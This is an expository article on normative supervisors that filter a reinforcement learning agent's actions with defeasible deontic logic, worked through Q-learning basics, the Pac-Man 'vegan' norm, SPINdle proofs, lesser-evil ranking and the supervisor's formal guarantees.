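# Normative supervisors that filter reinforcement learning policies with defeasible deontic logic

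## Norms, defeasible rules and learned policies

A normative supervisor is a program that filters the actions available to a trained software agent. The agent has learned by trial and error which action tends to bring the most reward in each situation. Before each move, the supervisor receives a description of the situation and a list of the available actions, uses formal logic to determine which of them a written set of norms allows, and removes the rest. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If every available action breaks some norm, the supervisor ranks them and returns the least bad. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes the supervisor as an external reasoning module with a set of norms, a translator that turns the norms and current facts into logical rules, and a theorem prover that draws conclusions from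 those rules.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They objected to writing norms into the reward that an agent learns to maximise, because this does not guarantee the behaviour the designer wants and the trained agent cannot explain why one action complies and another does not. They also objected that even a small change to the norms means training again from scratch. The supervisor instead keeps the norms outside the learned part, in a norm base that people can read and edit. How strong these objections are depends on what exactly a reinforcement learner learns.

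### States, rewards and Q-values

As an example, a delivery robot moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. The cell it occupies is its *state*. In each state it can choose the *action* Left, Right or Wait. After every action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, which is −1 for the time spent, plus 10 if the robot arrives in C, where the task ends. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, such as Right in both A and B.

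The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step into the future multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, going right from B has the Q-value −1 + 10 = 9. Going right from A has −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and going left from B, which leads back to A, has −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so the robot goes right.

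In this corridor every action has only one possible outcome, but the general model, a Markov decision process, also allows random outcomes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R⟩ of the states, the actions available in each state, the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward. Q-values are then averages over the possible outcomes.

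Nobody gives the robot these numbers. In Q-learning, the method that most of the work on supervisors uses, the agent starts from a guess and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent has just experienced and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the guess. If the guess for going right from B starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the first arrival in C raises it to 4.5, the second raises it to 6.75, and further arrivals bring it closer to 9. During training the agent occasionally takes a random action, since otherwise it would never try the alternatives.

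Suppose that a norm forbids the robot to enter B because the floor there is wet. A designer who puts the norm into the reward has to pick a penalty. With a penalty of 10, going right from A is worth 7.1 − 10 = −2.9. Waiting in A forever loses 1 point a step, which adds up to −10 after discounting, so the robot still drives across the wet floor. Only a penalty above 17.1 keeps it in A. The norm also cannot be recovered from the figure −2.9, and if the floor dries and the norm lapses, the robot has to learn its Q-values again.

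Realistic norms make the designer's job harder. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of drivers who may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To treat the second norm as an exception to the first, a system needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a rule about safety, perhaps that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. Whether one action in one state complies therefore depends on four norms. Listing and penalising every noncompliant pair of state and action is impractical when there are very many states.

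Neufeld qualifies the complaint about guarantees. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who also put norms into the reward, proved that every optimal policy of their rewritten problem is ethical. The proof assumes that at least one policy breaks no norms, so it leaves open what happens when some violation is unavoidable. According to Alcaraz, systems that reason explicitly from stated norms are transparent but often struggle in large, continuous or uncertain environments, where learning does well. Combining the two approaches is an attempt to get the advantages of both.

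### The Pac-Man game

Most of the experiments use a version of the arcade game Pac-Man written at UC Berkeley. In the standard layout, Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells that holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Each ghost keeps going forward until it reaches an intersection, where it picks one of the open directions at random. Pac-Man can move north, south, east or west, or stop. The player gets 10 points for each food pellet and loses 1 point at every time step. Eating all the food pellets wins the game and adds 500 points, while running into a ghost ends the game in a loss and subtracts 500. The maze also has two power pellets. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become "scared", and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

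The game has far too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimates them as a weighted sum of a few features and learns the weights. The features Neufeld lists are the distance to the nearest food pellet, whether the next move will eat a pellet, and the number of ghosts one step away. An agent with a single ghost feature cannot tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learns to avoid both. With separate features for the two kinds, it learns to hunt the scared ones.

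This research repeatedly uses a norm that forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues took this "vegan" rule from Noothigattu and colleagues, who trained an agent to follow it in 2019. The rule is a useful test because an agent that plays well has a strong incentive to break it. Following it lowers the highest possible score from 2170 to 1370, since the agent gives up the 800 points for eating both ghosts after each of the two power pellets. The remaining 1370 points are the 1470 for the pellets and the win, minus about 100 lost as time passes.

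### Regulative and constitutive norms

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, distinguishes two sorts of norm. One sort, the *regulative norm*, obliges, forbids or permits something. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds, so if q holds, one can conclude O(p), that p is obligatory now. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so F(p) is the same as O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". A violation occurs when something is obligatory but is not the case. Neufeld considers only norms that apply at every moment their condition holds, such as wearing a helmet whenever one rides a bicycle. The framework does not cover obligations to get something done eventually, such as doing the shopping after one's spouse has asked.

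A *constitutive norm* states that one thing counts as another in a given context. Alcaraz gives the example that taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, provided the person is not the shop's manager. Such norms connect what an agent can observe to the terms used in prohibitions. Without one, the facts "the item has left the shop" and "nobody has paid" do not imply a breach of the norm against theft. Pac-Man also needs constitutive norms, because the agent has an action called North but none called "eat a ghost". A constitutive norm must state that moving north counts as eating a ghost when a scared ghost is within reach to the north.

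Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) that in more complex settings, the supervisor's reasoning will be only as accurate as the agent's picture of its surroundings.

An action is *weakly permitted* if the norms do not make its opposite obligatory. A *strong permission* is explicit and usually creates an exception to a ban that would otherwise apply. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) mentions the sign "No admittance. Authorised personnel only", which permits some people to do what it forbids everyone else to do. It is hard to make sense of that sign in a logic that treats permission merely as the absence of a contrary obligation, because the permission holds despite a general ban.

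### Rules that can lose

Defeasible deontic logic represents such norms as rules. "Defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three types of rule, and the subscript O marks a rule whose conclusion is an obligation.

- A *strict rule*, a →O b, admits no exception: whenever a holds, b is obligatory.
- A *defeasible rule*, a ⇒O b, yields the obligation to do b unless something stands against it.
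- A *defeater*, a ⇝O b, never yields an obligation. All it can do is block a rule for the opposite, ¬b.

A *superiority relation*, written >, determines which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. A *defeasible theory* consists of a set of facts, the regulative rules, the constitutive rules and the superiority relation. The vegan rule is written ⇒O ¬eat(pacman, ghost), with nothing before the arrow because it applies everywhere. Neufeld and colleagues made it defeasible so that they could later add norms that conflict with it.

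Governatori and colleagues use a traffic case to show why defeaters are needed, even though an ordinary rule for the opposite could also block a ban. Suppose one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights and a second makes them obligatory where a "U-turn permitted" sign stands. If the second rule is stronger, drivers who see the sign must turn round, which is absurd. If neither rule is stronger, the most one can conclude is that a U-turn is weakly permitted. A defeater cancels the ban without adding a duty, as an explicit permission should. The supervisor encodes its strong permissions as defeaters.

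The logic is also sceptical, meaning that it draws no conclusion from an unresolved conflict. Governatori and colleagues imagine a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another obliges them to enter in an emergency. If an ambulance arrives in an emergency and neither rule is ranked above the other, the logic derives neither a ban nor a duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Whoever writes the norm base has to rank the emergency rule above the ban for the ambulance to have a duty to enter.

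### How the logic proves an obligation

To prove that p is obligatory, one needs a rule for p whose conditions hold and must deal with every rule for ¬p. Neufeld and colleagues state the condition as follows, where D is the defeasible theory and +∂O p means that p is defeasibly provable as an obligation. R[p] is the set of regulative rules that conclude p, and Rsd[p] is the set of strict or defeasible rules among them. A rule is *applicable* if all its conditions hold and *discarded* if at least one fails.

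D ⊢ +∂O p requires that

1. some rule r in Rsd[p] is applicable, and
2. for every rule s in R[¬p], one of the following is true:
   - (a) s is discarded;
   - (b) s is strict or defeasible, and some applicable t in R[p] has t > s;
   - (c) s is a defeater, and some applicable t in Rsd[p] has t > s.

The proof has three phases, like an argument. The first clause requires an argument for p. The second covers the counter-arguments, which are the rules for ¬p, and (a) to (c) give the ways to rebut them. In (b), the stronger rule t may be a defeater, because a permission can overcome an opposing obligation. Overcoming a permission, as in (c), requires a rule that creates an obligation, because two permissions do not contradict each other.

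Take three rules, adapted from an example by Neufeld and colleagues, with content from a case about weekend driving that Governatori and colleagues use:

r0: pollution ⇒O ¬car  
r1: emergency ⇝O car  
r2: emergency ⇒O car, with r2 > r0

If r0 and r1 are the only rules, then on a day with heavy pollution and no emergency, r0 is applicable and supports the obligation to leave the car at home. The only possible counter-argument is r1, but its condition fails, so clause (a) discards it. The obligation therefore holds, and driving is forbidden.

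In an emergency, r0 is still the argument for the ban on driving, but r1 also applies. Because r1 is a defeater, the ban holds under clause (c) only if there is a stronger rule against driving. No such rule exists, so the ban no longer holds and driving is strongly permitted. Driving does not become obligatory, because under the first clause only strict or defeasible rules can support an obligation, and r1 is neither.

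With r2 added, we can try to prove that driving is obligatory. The argument is r2, and the counter-argument is r0, which still applies because the pollution remains. For the rebuttal, clause (b) requires an applicable rule for driving that is stronger than r0. Since r2 is such a rule, the proof succeeds and driving is obligatory. Without the statement r2 > r0, the proof would fail at the rebuttal, as it did for the ambulance.

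If r0 had been a strict rule, these exceptions would have made no difference. The fuller version of the condition in Neufeld makes this explicit by also requiring, for a defeasible proof of p, that facts and strict rules do not already establish the opposite.

Governatori and colleagues show that the logic cannot prove both that driving is obligatory and that it is forbidden, provided the facts do not already contain such a conflict and the superiority relation has no cycles. If it proved both, every applicable rule for either conclusion would be weaker than some applicable rule for the other. With a finite number of rules, that is possible only if the superiority relation has a cycle.

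### Duties that arise from a broken duty

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* applies only when someone has violated another obligation. The standard example is Forrester's "gentle murder" from 1984, which Neufeld retells in three statements: you ought not to murder; if you murder, you ought to murder gently; you do murder. The second statement is the contrary-to-duty obligation. The sensible conclusion is that you now ought to murder gently, though you are still violating the original prohibition.

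The case is awkward for standard deontic logic, in which an obligation extends to whatever logically follows from its content and nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Murdering gently entails murdering, so the duty to murder gently implies a duty to murder, which contradicts the first statement, that murder is forbidden.

Defeasible deontic logic avoids the gentle murder paradox because it derives obligations only through rules. If the norms are ⇒O ¬murder and murder ⇒O gentle, and a murder is taking place, both obligations follow, but no rule derives a duty to murder from the duty to be gentle. An obligation also does not imply that its content is true, so the duty not to murder is consistent with the fact of murder, and the pair counts as a violation. The problem can return if the norm base also contains a rule by which the ban on murder implies a ban on gentle murder. That rule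 would conflict with the duty to be gentle, and the designer would have to rank the two.

A milder version of the gentle murder arises in law, where a second duty can make up for breaking the first. Governatori and colleagues describe a contract under which a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5 per cent interest, or else 10 per cent. A customer who pays the 10 per cent has legally honoured the contract, but if the clauses are written as three separate rules, that customer has broken two of them. Their logic therefore has a connective, ⊗, that chains the duties into a single rule, so that meeting a later duty still counts as compliance, but to a lower degree.

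Neufeld calls the contract type *compensatory* and the murder type *sub-ideal*. Under a compensatory norm, the agent may break the first duty as often as it likes, as long as it makes amends. Under a sub-ideal norm, it should break the first duty only when it has no other choice, and should then fulfil the second. The difference is large for an agent that maximises reward, because a compensatory norm lets it break the first duty and make amends whenever that earns more reward. Neufeld's tests of the supervisor concentrate on sub-ideal norms.

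### Origins of the approach

Modern deontic logic goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper *Deontic logic*. Its standard system has well-known defects besides the gentle murder. In Ross's paradox, for example, the obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. Logicians have proposed many repairs, but Neufeld points out that reasoning in most of the richer systems takes a lot of computation and that few of them have a usable theorem prover. Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and several co-authors developed over the 2000s and 2010s, is one of the exceptions. Its theorem prover is called SPINdle.

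Governatori also co-wrote the 2021 paper with Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci and Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien in Vienna. Neufeld and colleagues chose the logic because it is simple enough to compute with, handles exceptions, and lets people trace how it reached a conclusion. They connected SPINdle to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. Their 2022 journal paper extended the tests to permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations, and Neufeld's 2023 dissertation added more games and ways of using the supervisor during training. When the supervisor filters the actions of an already trained agent, the theorem prover runs while the agent acts, so the norms can change during operation. Norms that an agent learned in training cannot be changed this way, and neither can a shield, a filter that engineers compute beforehand from a safety specification in temporal logic.

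## How the supervisor filters and ranks a policy's actions

Because the theorem prover runs while the agent acts, the supervisor must finish its work between one move and the next. In an ordinary agent, a component that Neufeld and colleagues call the localisation module works out the current state and the possible actions and passes both to the policy. They place the supervisor between this module and the policy, which then chooses only from the actions the supervisor passes on.

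Neufeld expresses this as a change to a single set. If A(s) is the set of actions possible in state s, the ordinary policy picks

π(s) ∈ argmax Q(s, a) for a in A(s)

and the filtered policy picks

π_N(s) ∈ argmax Q(s, a) for a in A_N(s)

where N stands for the norms in force. A_N(s) is the compliant set, as long as that set contains at least one action. Otherwise it contains the actions that come out best in the lesser-evil ranking. The Q-values stay the same throughout, and the policy learns nothing from having its options removed. This is run-time filtering, which Neufeld calls online compliance checking.

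One step goes as follows:

1. The localisation module reports the state and the possible actions.
2. The front-end translator turns the state into facts.
3. The back-end translator turns the norm base into rules.
4. The theorem prover SPINdle combines facts and rules and returns its conclusions.
5. The supervisor deletes every action that the conclusions forbid.
6. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value among the rest.

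### Turning the state into facts

Pac-Man's supervisor receives only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. The front-end translator writes these as statements such as pacman(2,3), for "Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3", and scared(ghost). It leaves out walls because the localisation module has already removed the moves that would run into one, and food pellets because no norm refers to them.

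Neufeld also describes a general version for environments whose states have labels. In the corridor example, the label might be "wet". The translator adds the fact wet in a state with the label and ¬wet in a state without it.

In both versions, the translator works without a model of how the environment behaves, such as the probability that a ghost turns left at a junction. A shield needs such a model because it has to cover possible future states. The supervisor is therefore easier to attach to an agent, but, as Neufeld acknowledges, it can only prevent actions that are a problem immediately.

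### Turning norms into rules

Most obligations and prohibitions translate directly into defeasible rules, and a priority between two norms becomes a pair in the superiority relation. A constitutive norm about states, "p counts as q in context c", becomes the strict rule c, p →C q. The subscript C means that the conclusion is a fact rather than an obligation.

The defeater that encodes a strong permission blocks a ban but produces no conclusion that other rules could use. Neufeld therefore translates a permission to do p when q holds into two rules. The first, q ⇒P p, derives the permission, and the second, P(p) ⇝O p, blocks the ban. The first rule lets one permission lead to another. For example, an agent that may pick up wood may then also cut it.

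The translator also has to encode the fact that the agent can take only one action at a time. It does this with *non-concurrence* rules, which turn an obligation to perform one action into a ban on every other. If a norm obliged Pac-Man to stop, the rules O(Stop) ⇒O ¬North, O(Stop) ⇒O ¬East and so on would forbid all the moves, leaving only Stop. The first version of the supervisor omitted these rules because the vegan norm base never obliges Pac-Man to take a specific action. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* makes them a standard part of the theory.

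### From "do not eat ghosts" to "do not go north"

Constitutive norms about actions are more complicated. The norm that going north counts as eating a scared ghost applies only if the ghost is "in north range", which a second constitutive norm defines. A ghost is in north range if its cell is at most one step from the cell that Pac-Man would enter by going north. Neufeld and colleagues measure this by Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells. Each action leads to a different cell, so there are five such ranges, including one for Stop.

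The range includes neighbouring cells because Pac-Man does not know where the ghost will go next. Neufeld and colleagues adopt what they call a "cautious" model, in which any action that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as a violation. The supervisor therefore forbids moving into a cell next to a scared ghost, even though the ghost might not step into that cell. This is sometimes stricter than necessary. A ghost walking away down a corridor will not turn round before the next junction, but the facts include only its position, so the supervisor treats it like an approaching ghost.

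The 2021 paper gives the range as "one or fewer" cells, while Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 article gives it as a distance of 1. Taken literally, the 2022 wording would exclude a ghost already in the target cell, so "one or fewer" must be the intended range.

A further difficulty is the direction of the inference. The obvious translation of "going north counts as eating" is North →C eat. From this rule and the ban on eating, a person would conclude that Pac-Man must not go north. The prover would not, because no rule here has ¬North as its conclusion. The feature of the logic that avoids the gentle murder paradox makes extra work for the designer here. The back-end translator therefore turns the norm round and writes it as

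scared(ghost), inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North

Going north is forbidden if the ghost is scared, the ghost is in north range, and eating it is forbidden. The other four actions have rules of the same form.

### Why the supervisor writes some rules afresh

The back-end translator produces only the range rules whose conditions hold in the current state, and it repeats this whenever the facts change. A norm base with a range rule for every combination of Pac-Man's cell, the ghost's cell and the action would need as many as 5,500 rules, because the maze has 220 cells, each with up to five actions and up to five ghost positions in range of each action. Nearly all of these rules would be irrelevant at any given moment.

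Neufeld and colleagues found this faster than giving SPINdle all the rules at once. According to *SPINdle*, a page from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, the program computes a theory's "extension", which is the full set of its conclusions. Lam and Governatori, in *The making of SPINdle*, describe it as an open-source Java reasoner that other programs can embed and that can handle more than a million rules. But its running time still grows with the number of rules, and the supervisor calls it at every move. Neufeld adds that a theory full of unused rules would be harder for a person to read.

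### One state from start to finish

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) with no walls nearby, and a scared ghost is directly north of him at (2,4). The second ghost is far away. The front-end translator produces three relevant facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) and scared(ghost).

The back-end translator supplies the ban, ⇒O ¬eat, and the five rules that connect eating to the actions. It then checks the ranges. North leads to (2,4), where the ghost is, so the distance is 0. Stop leaves Pac-Man at (2,3), one step from the ghost. The other three actions lead to cells at a distance of 2. The translator therefore writes two range rules:

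pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) →C inNorthRange  
pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) →C inStopRange

SPINdle can now prove that North is forbidden. The ban on eating has no conditions and no rule opposes it, so O(¬eat) holds. The first range rule and the facts give inNorthRange. All three conditions of the rule against going north therefore hold, and no rule supports a duty to go north, so O(¬North) follows. Stop is forbidden by the same argument. The proof fails for East because inEastRange cannot be derived, so the prover discards the rule against going east, and East is weakly permitted. South and West are permitted for the same reason.

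The supervisor then finds the set of compliant actions. Neufeld and colleagues first described this step for an agent that can perform several actions at once. Their procedure ignores conclusions that don't concern possible actions, adds each obligatory action to every solution, and removes each forbidden one. Pac-Man performs one action at a time, so a shorter procedure can start with all possible actions and delete each action a for which the prover has derived O(¬a). Neufeld proves that the remaining set is either compliant or empty. The original procedure also returns an empty set if SPINdle fails to return a full set of conclusions, which Neufeld and colleagues expect when a theory contradicts itself.

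The table shows the result with invented Q-values, of the kind an agent might have if it had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Action | Cell it leads to | Distance from the ghost | Supervisor | Invented Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2,4) | 0 | removes it | 310 |
| Stop | (2,3) | 1 | removes it | 240 |
| East | (3,3) | 2 | keeps it | 121 |
| West | (1,3) | 2 | keeps it | 118 |
| South | (2,2) | 2 | keeps it | 97 |

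The supervisor makes Pac-Man go east instead of going north and eating the ghost. If East had been the policy's first choice, the supervisor would have changed nothing. If the ghost had not been scared, the supervisor would have allowed all five actions, because the norm is only about eating ghosts, and the policy handles avoiding capture.

The value of 121 for East is somewhat misleading. The agent learned without the norm, so the value includes the expected reward for coming back for the ghost, which the supervisor will also forbid. The filtered agent therefore picks the best remaining action using estimates that include rewards it will not be allowed to collect.

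The example also shows how much the supervisor depends on the designer who writes its norm base. If the designer had forgotten that standing still can count as eating a ghost, the supervisor would have kept Stop. Stop has the next-best Q-value, so Pac-Man would have stood still until the ghost walked into it. Neufeld says errors can enter when norms are translated into rules. Each rule has to apply in the right circumstances, have the right effect, and combine properly with the other rules.

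### When every action is forbidden

Sometimes the filter removes every possible action. In an example Neufeld and colleagues give from one of their vegan games, a scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man, another is just round the corner to the northwest, and the only possible actions are East, West and Stop. If Pac-Man is at (2,3) again, the ghosts could be at (3,3) and (1,4). East leads into the first ghost's cell, and Stop leaves Pac-Man next to it. West leads to (1,3), which is next to the second ghost. All three actions are forbidden, but Pac-Man has to do one of them.

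The supervisor now runs SPINdle once more for each possible action, in a way that Neufeld and colleagues call unconventional. For each action a, it adds the fact O(a) to the theory, as if the agent had a duty to do a. The conclusions no longer matter. The supervisor looks instead at the prover's *inference log*, which classifies every rule as applied, defeated or discarded, and computes

score(a) = number of applied rules − number of defeated rules

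A fact overrides any defeasible rule for the opposite, so if O(East) is a fact, the rule that forbids East is defeated. Each defeated rule represents a norm that going east would break, and each applied rule represents a norm the agent would still follow. Discarded rules do not count because their conditions do not hold. This method requires the norms to be defeasible, which is one reason the translator makes them so even when they have no exceptions.

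In the example, the ranking depends on four rules: the ban on eating ghosts and the bans on East, West and Stop that follow from it. The range rules apply whichever action the supervisor assumes, so they add the same amount to every score and can be left out.

| Assumed duty | Ban on eating | Ban on East | Ban on West | Ban on Stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(East) | applied | defeated | applied | applied | 3 − 1 = 2 |
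| O(West) | applied | applied | defeated | applied | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| O(Stop) | applied | applied | applied | defeated | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The scores are equal, so the supervisor returns all three actions and the policy chooses among them by Q-value. An agent whose Q-values favor eating ghosts will go east. Neufeld and colleagues report the same outcome for the real state, in which every action was equally bad.

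A second norm can break the tie. If the norm base also forbids Pac-Man from entering the cell (1,3), it gains two rules, the ban on entering that cell and a second ban on West that follows from it. If the supervisor assumes O(West), both bans on West are now defeated and four rules are applied, for a score of 2. If it assumes O(East) or O(Stop), one rule is defeated and five are applied, for a score of 4. The supervisor drops West and lets the policy choose between the other two. Each further broken rule lowers the score by two, because it moves from the applied group to the defeated one.

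It may seem odd that the ban on eating counts as applied in the first table when each of the three actions risks eating a ghost. In that simple translation, no rule leads from a duty to go east to a duty to eat, so the log registers a conflict only with the ban on the move. For their tests with contrary-to-duty obligations, Neufeld and colleagues added rules that make this connection, such as

scared(ghost), inEastRange, O(East) ⇒O eat

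and ranked them above the vegan rule. Assuming O(East) then defeats the ban on eating itself. In the example, this happens for all three actions, so the tie remains.

Neufeld and colleagues took the idea of counting from the "economy principle" of Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas. The principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The score does not separately measure how serious a violation is, so a designer who considers one norm more important has to express this through the number of rules.

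### A second way to test an action

The method described so far removes an action only if the prover can derive a ban on that action. This works for prohibitions, but it can fail for duties that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Suppose the corridor robot has a duty to give way, and both Left and Wait count as giving way. The supervisor should remove Right and keep the other two. To derive a ban on Right, the designer might add rules by which a duty to give way implies both a duty to go left and a duty to wait. But the robot can do only one of these, so the non-concurrence rules turn each duty into a ban on the other action, and the theory contradicts itself. Neufeld analyses an abstract version of this problem and concludes that the first method cannot handle some combinations of obligations and constitutive norms.

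Neufeld's dissertation therefore adds a second method, which tests each action in turn. The method adds the action as a fact, runs the prover, and checks whether anything is obligatory but not proved to hold. With Right as a fact, giving way is obligatory but the prover cannot show that the robot gives way, so Right is a violation. With Left or Wait as a fact, the prover can show that the robot gives way, so the supervisor keeps both.

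This method can use the straightforward translation of constitutive norms. In the earlier Pac-Man state, the rule scared(ghost), inNorthRange, North →C eat is now enough. If North is a fact, the rule implies that Pac-Man eats a ghost, which it ought not to do, so the supervisor removes North.

The method also needs a default rule. The vegan rule makes *not eating* obligatory, so with East as a fact, the prover has to show that Pac-Man is not eating a ghost. Failing to prove that it is eating one is not enough. The designer therefore has to add ⇒C ¬eat, by which Pac-Man counts as not eating unless another rule shows that it is. Neufeld's norm bases for a game about a travelling merchant contain defaults of this kind.

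If no action passes, the second method counts each action's unfulfilled obligations and returns the actions with the fewest. It does not need to run the prover again because it already has the conclusions for every action. The first method runs the prover once in most states and needs extra runs only when every action is forbidden. With three possible actions, the first method runs the prover at most four times, while the second always runs it three times. Neufeld used the first method for the Pac-Man experiments, where speed mattered because each test consisted of a thousand games, and the second for the smaller merchant game.

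Neufeld notes that a different reasoning engine could replace SPINdle. Alcaraz has since built a related system, π-NoCCHIO, in which "advisors" do the reasoning by weighing arguments for and against applying a norm in a given context. π-NoCCHIO builds on an earlier architecture, Jiminy, which uses arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement.

### The violation record and the explanation

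Whenever the compliant set is empty, the supervisor writes a violation record. In the 2021 version, this is a time-stamped file that describes the game state. Neufeld's dissertation gives a fuller description, in which the record contains the lesser-evil actions that the supervisor returned and the information that the agent had sent it, including the possible actions and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.

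The record does not need to contain the proof, because the same state and norm base always lead to the same conclusions. To find out why a violation occurred, someone can resubmit the stored state to the supervisor and inspect the theory it builds and the conclusions that follow. They can also change the norm base and resubmit the state to see whether the new norms would have made a difference. Neufeld and colleagues did this with the state between the two ghosts when they tested a contrary-to-duty obligation.

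The supervisor adds to the record only when it judges that no compliant action exists, so if the norm base misses a violation, the supervisor allows the action and records nothing.

A person can reconstruct the explanation as a chain of rules. For the state with one ghost to the north, the explanation would be that Pac-Man may not go north because the ghost at (2,4) is scared and in range, so going north counts as eating it, and eating ghosts is forbidden. Someone who disagrees can identify the step they think is wrong, such as the definition of the range, and change that rule without changing the others.

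The chain of derivations can also start from a more abstract norm. In one of Neufeld's norm bases, the only regulative norm is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Constitutive norms add that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives that Pac-Man must not eat persons, then that he must not eat ghosts, and therefore that he must not go north in this state. The supervisor removes the same actions as under the vegan rule, but the explanation now includes the reason for the ban on eating ghosts.

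Following such a chain through a list of conclusions takes some effort, and later work on the logic tries to make it easier. Houdini, a newer Java reasoner for defeasible deontic logic, works forward from the facts to derive everything that follows from a theory. In *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues want to get explicit proofs from Houdini as well as conclusions.

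Even a complete proof would explain only the supervisor's part in the decision. It can show why North and Stop were unavailable at (2,3), but Pac-Man went east instead of west because the learned estimate was 121 for east and 118 for west, and the proof does not explain where those numbers came from.

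## What has been proved about the filter

There are a few proofs about the supervisor, and they are short. Most concern the defeasible theory that the supervisor builds for a single state, and one concerns the Pac-Man maze. Their value depends mainly on their assumptions.

### The theory does not contradict itself

Neufeld and colleagues first prove that the theory for vegan Pac-Man is consistent, meaning that one can't derive both a statement and its negation from it, or derive that the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden. A theory is consistent if its facts and strict rules do not contradict each other and its superiority relation has no cycles. The facts give only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whether a ghost is scared, so no fact negates another. The constitutive rules conclude that something is in range, and no rule concludes the opposite. Every regulative rule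 concludes with a prohibition. No two rules conflict, so the superiority relation is empty.

The proof is easy because the norm base is simple, and a designer has to repeat it for each new norm base. When Neufeld and colleagues later added a contrary-to-duty obligation, they had to rank some rules above the vegan rule and check that the ranking still contained no cycle.

Neufeld's dissertation leaves out the condition on strict rules and requires only that the facts do not contradict each other. By that definition, a theory with the fact a and the strict rules a →C b and a →C ¬b is consistent, although it proves both b and ¬b. The translator writes constitutive norms about states as strict rules, so a designer should check the fuller condition from the 2022 article.

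A consistent theory can forbid every action available to the agent. For example, when Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts, the theory forbids East, West and Stop, and these three prohibitions do not contradict one another.

### An empty set or a compliant one

The central result is that the filter returns either the empty set or a compliant set. Neufeld and colleagues define a compliant set as a non-empty set of possible actions that violate no norm and do not exclude each other. The proof follows the steps of the procedure. If the theory contained a contradiction about an action, the procedure would return the empty set. Otherwise it removes impossible and forbidden actions and keeps obligatory ones, so the remaining actions meet the definition.

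For an agent that takes one action at a time, the proof nearly restates the definition of compliance. Neufeld defines the compliant actions as those for which the prover cannot derive a ban, and the algorithm deletes exactly the actions for which it can. The theorem therefore guarantees compliance only in this sense. With the obvious translation North →C eat, the prover derives no ban on North, so North counts as compliant and the theorem holds even though Pac-Man eats the ghost.

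The second method, which tests each action as if the agent had taken it, has a better definition of a violation. Neufeld proves the same theorem for this method, and here the theorem does exclude North.

Neufeld also proves that when no action complies, the second method returns the actions that leave the fewest obligations unfulfilled. There is no general proof of this for the first method, because its score depends on how the designer translates the constitutive norms. The second method's count also depends on how the designer divides up the norms. Neufeld uses this to settle some conflicts by stating the more important duty twice under different names, so that breaking it counts twice.

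### The time the reasoning takes

The third result is that the prover can compute all the conclusions of a theory in time linear in its size, which Neufeld measures as the number of distinct atoms plus the number of rules. The proof relies on rewriting the theory, in linear time, as an equivalent one without defeaters or a superiority relation. The prover can then work forwards from the facts, removing conditions as it settles them, so it handles each condition of each rule only once.

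The lesser-evil ranking in the first method needs one run for each possible action, on a theory with one extra fact. Every action appears in the theory, so the number of actions is smaller than the theory's size. The total time is therefore polynomial, growing at most with the square of that size. In Pac-Man it is well below this bound because there are never more than five actions.

These bounds take a finished theory as given and describe how the time grows. They do not limit how many rules a norm base needs, so the theorem would still hold if a translator wrote out all 5,500 range rules at every move.

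### Positions that force a violation

According to Neufeld and colleagues, the vegan rule is impossible for Pac-Man to follow in only two kinds of maze position. Either he is between two scared ghosts that cover both ways out, or he is in a dead end with a scared ghost at the only exit.

Because the theory is consistent, the filter can return no actions only if every possible action is forbidden. The proof then considers separate cases for the number of directions in which Pac-Man can move. He can always stop, and he always has at least one open direction because no cell has walls on all sides.

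- With one open direction he is in a dead end, and one ghost is enough to trap him.
- With two he is in a corridor or at one of the maze's 16 corners, and it takes two ghosts.
- With three or four, Neufeld and colleagues argue, one direction must remain free because there are only two ghosts.

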